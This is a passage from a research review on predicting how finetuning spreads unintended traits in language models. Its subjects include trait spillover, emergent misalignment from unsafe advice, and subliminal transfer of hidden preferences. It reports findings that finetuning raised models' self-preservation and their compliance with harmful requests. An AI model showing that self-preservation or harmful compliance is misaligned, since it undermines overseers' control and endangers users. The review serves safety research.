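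Two of the five main studies score forecasts by rank correlation. They list every pair of a trained trait and a measured trait, rank the pairs by forecast change and by observed change, and compare the two orders. A score of 1 means the orders match, and 0 means they are unrelated. The score ignores size, so a forecast with every side effect ten times too large could still score 1. Two other studies use R², which takes size into account. It is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A negative R² means guessing the average would have been more accurate. The fifth study compares the forecast rates directly with the observed ones.

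### Spillover among 24 traits

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* reports the broadest test so far, covering 24 traits that include narcissism, cooperation, certainty and willingness to help with harmful requests. The researchers brought out each trait in four ways: an instruction in the system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, finetuning on 50 example answers with rank-32 LoRA, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait. They used Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, but did not try every method on every model. Then they measured all 24 traits again.

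A language model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. To get a trait's score, the researchers converted the grades to log-odds, averaged them over at least 100 test questions, and divided by the standard deviation of the log-odds across questions and models. The spillover from trait A to trait B is B's score after eliciting A minus B's score before. Log-odds stretch the ends of the scale, so a small change in a trait that was almost always present can register as a large spillover. Before the division, a rise from 50 to 60 counts as 0.40, while a rise from 89 to 99 counts as 2.14.

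Side effects were typically about a quarter the size of the intended change (median ratio 0.27) and grew with it. The researchers left out 24 of the 240 runs, which had barely changed the trait they targeted.

Two of the couplings would have been hard to guess. Finetuning a model to claim that it is sentient raised its self-preservation by 1.10. Finetuning it to be cooperative raised its compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and made it more punitive. These figures are averages over the three models, and each effect went in the same direction in all three.

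The researchers then compared ways of forecasting the spillover from finetuning:

| Basis of the forecast | Training it requires | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The same finetuning on the other models | One run on each | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking for the trait | None | 0.58 |
| Average side effect of finetuning the same model on other traits | Many runs | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | One run | 0.42 |
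| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | None | about 0.35 |
| Finetuning the same model on neutral data | A few runs | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human personality traits | None | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | None | 0.24 |
| Symmetry (the spillover from B to A) | One run on each measured trait | 0.18 |

A correlation of 0.71 accounts for about half of the variation in rank, and a correlation of 0.35 accounts for about an eighth. The researchers ran each experiment once, so it is unknown how much better a perfect forecaster could do. If results from a second run with a different random seed would have correlated with the first at only 0.8, 0.71 is close to the limit for any forecaster.

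System prompts predicted side effects well for a method that uses so little compute. Examples in the prompt were less reliable, with a correlation of 0.67 for the base model but only 0.16 for the assistant made from it. The human-personality forecast depends partly on Claude, which turned the psychological findings into a full set of predictions. It worked well for side effects on narcissism and power-seeking but failed for self-preservation, which has no close human counterpart.

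Symmetry failed because many couplings run mainly one way. Finetuning on honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but finetuning on narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. A developer who trains a model to be narcissistic in order to find out which good traits protect against narcissism would miss this one. (With reinforcement learning, symmetry worked much better, at 0.56.)

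### Side effects that do not depend on the trained trait

One of the better forecasts in the table doesn't depend on which trait was trained. It predicts that trait B will shift by the average of its changes after finetuning on every other trait, which the researchers call average drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average drift was towards caring less about the user (−0.99), claiming sentience more (+0.72) and complying more with harmful requests (+0.56).

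If finetuning on almost anything makes Qwen3.5-9B more compliant with harmful requests, much of the 0.84 in the cooperation result may have little to do with cooperation. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one is an average over three models, but the part that almost any finetuning would produce looks more like the loss of earlier safety training than an entangled solution.

The direction of the drift supports this reading. Across the 24 traits, the drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the assistant, so finetuning mostly moved the assistant back towards its base. A developer with access to the base model can measure that difference before finetuning. The researchers did not test how well the difference predicts drift in advance, and they studied the relationship in only one assistant.

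Zhang and colleagues found something similar with text written by people. They finetuned models on Stack Exchange answers to chemistry questions, using either the most upvoted answer or the most downvoted one. Both sets caused some broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more.

The side effects of finetuning also depend on which model wrote the training answers. In an earlier version of the spillover experiments, the researchers finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on neutral answers from three other models. Llama's traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers when that model was Qwen3-8B (correlation 0.90) or GPT-4.1-mini (0.71). For Nemotron, the correlation was 0.38, no better than chance.

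### From one topic to another

The 24-trait study is about which traits change together. Forecasts are much more precise for the narrower problem of how far a single trait spreads to topics outside the training data. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) finetuned five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and on sycophantic answers about medicine or law. They then measured how often the same trait appeared in answers on other topics, such as cooking and home repairs.

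The two rates lie close to a straight line once both have gone through the probit function, written Φ⁻¹. The probit of a rate is the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 2.3% becomes about −2. If p is the rate on the training topic and q the rate on another topic, then

Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p),

where α and β are constants for that pair of topics.

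When OLMo-3-7B learned unsafe medical advice, the slope β for extreme sports was 0.82. As an invented example, suppose one such run gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions and 30% of sports questions. The probits are 0 and −0.52, so the intercept α is −0.52. If a stronger run reaches 90% on medicine (a probit of 1.28), the forecast for sports is −0.52 + 0.82 × 1.28 = 0.53, or 70%. If a weaker run reaches only 10% on medicine, the forecast is about 6%.

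With all five models pooled, including Falcon Mamba, which isn't a transformer, the line had an R² of at least 0.9 for each of the 14 pairs of topics in the main comparison. The good fit is partly due to the experiment's design, though. The learning rates spanned six orders of magnitude, so some runs learned almost nothing and others learned the trait almost completely, and almost any rising relationship looks strong over such a range.

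Predicting a model that was not used to fit the line is a harder test. The median R² was then 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice, and in 7 of the 50 unsafe-advice tests the forecast was worse than guessing the new model's average. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits. OLMo was the main exception, with a slope from sports to medicine of 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

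Used this way, the line estimates one measurement of a finetuned model from another. It can give a forecast before training only if the developer already knows how strongly the run will teach the trait. These experiments also don't show whether the line would hold for behaviours as different as insecure code and hostility, because both rates measure the same trait. The main judge was strict, rating 25.4% of a large sample of answers about medicine and home repairs as unsafe, while 4.3% counted as misaligned under the rubric from the original insecure-code experiment. The slopes were similar under both grading methods.

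### Settings that move a model along the line

Most training settings changed how far a model moved along the line without changing the line itself. In Qwen2.5-14B, the slopes for LoRA at ranks from 1 to 256 differed from those for full finetuning by at most 0.13, and varying the weight decay made no more difference than that. So a developer who uses these settings to reduce unsafe advice about sports will mostly do it by teaching the model less of the unsafe advice about medicine.

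This does not necessarily conflict with Drake and Eberstadt's finding that higher ranks reduced misalignment from insecure code. The stable slopes come from unsafe medical advice, which is openly harmful, so they do not show how rank affects misalignment from covertly harmful data.

Zhang and colleagues had also failed to escape the trade-off by changing the learning schedule. They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and better alignment than the other. On 320 questions about harmful topics, the largest alignment advantage in such a pair was about 1.5 points out of 100. On the 24 standard questions it was 16 points, but the largest advantage on the other test sets shrank steadily as they added questions, so most of the 16 points was probably noise.

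Choosing which layers to train did change the slope. Mukherjee and colleagues finetuned only three consecutive layers at a time and found that unsafe advice usually spread less readily when those layers came later in the network. For OLMo, the slope from medicine to sports was 1.15 when they trained the first three layers, 0.82 when they trained the whole model and 0.69 when they trained the last three layers. Training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons, each using one model and one pair of topics.

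A lower slope can still mean more spread when the rate on the training topic is low. If OLMo's three lines all passed through the invented point above, the forecasts for sports at 90% on medicine would be 83%, 70% and 64%, with the last layers lowest. At 10% on medicine, training the last layers would instead give the most unsafe sports advice (8%, against 2% for the first layers). The researchers therefore paired runs that had reached nearly the same rate on the training topic. Over all 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers lowered the rate on other topics by a median of 2 points. Where both runs had learned the trait well, with rates of at least 50%, the median reduction was 28 points.

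That is a large effect for such a simple change, but it did not appear for sycophancy, which spread to new topics almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained. Late-layer training can also restrict useful learning. When they finetuned Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, training only the late layers made improvements carry over less well to other kinds of text and other languages.

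Nobody has explained the effect of depth. Adding an unsafe direction to the activations worked best in the middle layers and showed no similar trend in slope, so a trait located in the early layers would not fully explain the effect. In line with Nadaf's results, a changed layer may need the unchanged weights after it to activate an existing persona, and the last three layers have hardly any weights after them.

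### Forecasts from activations

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast side effects without any training. They ran the original model on the training examples, recorded the activations at the last token of each, and averaged them separately for each layer. They then added a multiple of these averages to the model's activations while it answered test questions, and used its answers as the forecast. If Blank and colleagues are right that students in subliminal learning acquire something like a fixed vector, a method like this should find part of it.

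The researchers used datasets that teach a preference without mentioning it, much like the number lists from the cat-loving teacher. Searching for keywords and asking GPT-4o to look for hidden signals both found nothing. For Qwen3-14B, the activation method gave these forecasts of how often the model would name the favoured thing:

| Hidden preference | Before finetuning | Forecast | After finetuning |
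|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are good. The third has the right direction but is much too small. The same was true of a forecast for pandas in Qwen2.5-32B, where the method predicted 23% and finetuning produced 63%. The fourth, for New York, has the wrong sign. But finetuning on ordinary data of the same form also nearly eliminated New York from the answers (0.8%), so the drop was probably unrelated to the hidden preference. The method cannot predict such general changes, which resemble drift.

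The safety forecast erred in the other direction, overestimating the increase in unsafe answers. After finetuning on harmless instructions with no safety content, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 44.9% of adversarial prompts, up from 40.8% before finetuning, while the forecast was 52.1%.

These forecasts also depend on how strongly the researchers add the average. Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths and kept what they call the best result. In the safety test, a strength of 1 instead of 2 would have given 46.9%, much closer to the actual result, but someone who had not yet finetuned the model would not know which strength to choose. On Qwen3-14B, the method did take only about a fifth to a quarter of the computing time of finetuning, and four examples were enough to show that the preference for Reagan would rise.

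In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied traits that developers want. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its models, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, and trained four models on 49 of them, one value at a time. They trained the models by finetuning on example answers and by training on pairs of better and worse answers. To measure side effects, they put the models in situations where two values recommend different actions. The side effect on a value is the change in the model's score for it, divided by the largest change possible in that direction. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 is half of the possible increase, so the side effect is 0.5, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 is half of the possible decrease, so the side effect is −0.5.

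To forecast side effects, they represented each value by a direction. In one version, this was the average difference between the original model's activations on answers that support the value and on answers that oppose it. They expected values with similar directions to rise together. The best of these forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured side effects, compared with 0.05 for forecasts based on the values' written descriptions. Values with similar descriptions can therefore have quite different side effects. The directions came from generic examples, and using the actual training data instead did not significantly improve the forecast.

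Cosine similarity is symmetric, so this method cannot represent couplings that run mainly one way. Liu and colleagues also used the method to compare 64 models, each trained on a random set of six values. Models whose six directions were more alike kept to their values better after the researchers inserted a contrary answer as if the model had written it (a correlation of 0.43).

Activations can also help predict which questions will get bad answers. Zhang and colleagues used the original model's activations on each test question to predict, by regression, how harmless the finetuned model's answer would be. On questions held back from the fit, R² ranged from about 0.2 to 0.5. Activations from the base model worked about as well as those from the assistant, so whatever makes a question vulnerable seems to be present before safety training. But the regression is fitted to the finetuned model's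 scores on other questions, so someone has to test that model on some questions before predicting the rest. Li and colleagues used distance from the training data, which doesn't require such scores.

### What the explanations predict

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* directly compares several explanations. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 a written hypothesis, such as that finetuning learns the simplest feature, that traits are directions in activation space, or that training shifts a persona, and asked it to use that hypothesis to forecast all the spillovers. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.35, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 when Claude was given no hypothesis, so no explanation clearly improved its forecasts.

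This is a weak test of the explanations, because Claude had to turn a paragraph of theory into hundreds of numbers without seeing the inside of any model. The hypothesis based on subliminal learning got one of the best scores. It included advice to expect broad and unspecific side effects, which may have helped only because it happens to describe drift.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the side effects of finetuning correlated at about 0.9 between models trained by the same method on the same data, even across the Olmo and Qwen families. The correlations were only 0.58 to 0.69 between the two methods, which also used different data. The training method and data together therefore seem to matter more than the choice of model. Accidental overlap between features should give different models different side effects, so it can hardly be the main cause of these couplings, although shared test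 questions and shared drift must account for part of the agreement.

Side effects are easier to predict when the overlap comes from association, since related directions did predict related side effects. Even so, 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and Minegishi and colleagues' feature cosines did not predict which model families would become most misaligned. Geometry also failed to pick out opposite traits in an earlier version of the 24-trait experiments. Every finetuning run moved the activations partly in the same direction, and once the researchers removed that shared part, traits that ought to be opposites were no more opposed than random pairs.

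If the persona account is right, telling a model to adopt a trait and training it to do so should have similar side effects, because both change which character the model plays. The correlation of 0.58 for system prompts is good evidence for this, and the weaker match with human personality also supports it. But the account doesn't explain why finetuning and reinforcement learning on the same trait have such different side effects. A shortcut explanation fits that difference more easily, because the example answers used in finetuning contain cues of style and wording that a score in reinforcement learning does not. To predict side effects this way, researchers would have to specify in advance which cues matter, and nobody has yet made such a prediction by measuring them.

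Shared starting weights are not needed for most of this, since Llama took on traits from answers written by Qwen and GPT-4.1-mini.

### What a developer can learn before a run

The most reliable way to predict side effects is to finetune another model, which can be much smaller, on the same data and measure what changes. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with preference pairs, the side effects in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model correlated at 0.92 with those in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. But a smaller model is not a safe guide for every kind of data. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, insecure code barely affected Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters but clearly misaligned the one with 32 billion, so testing only a smaller model would have missed the problem.

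If no trial run is possible, a developer can put the intended trait in a system prompt, compare the assistant with its base model to see which way it is likely to drift, and test the model that wrote the training answers for unwanted traits it could pass on. None of these methods requires finetuning. Together they might predict side effects better than any one alone, though none of these studies has tested the combination.

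The size of a side effect is much harder to predict, as the Reagan forecast shows, and a forecast can miss a large effect entirely. In the 24-trait study, finetuning models to sound certain lowered their agreeableness by 2.2, one of the larger spillovers, although the forecast from human personality was about zero. Averages can also hide side effects. The GPT-4o models that misbehaved mainly when asked to answer in a Python template would have looked almost unchanged on ordinary test questions, so even a perfect forecast of those test results would have given little sign of the misbehaviour.

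All these methods also require someone to name the behaviour to predict. The 24 traits give 552 possible side effects, but a nineteenth-century persona is not among them, and hardly anyone would have thought to add it before the experiment with obsolete bird names.
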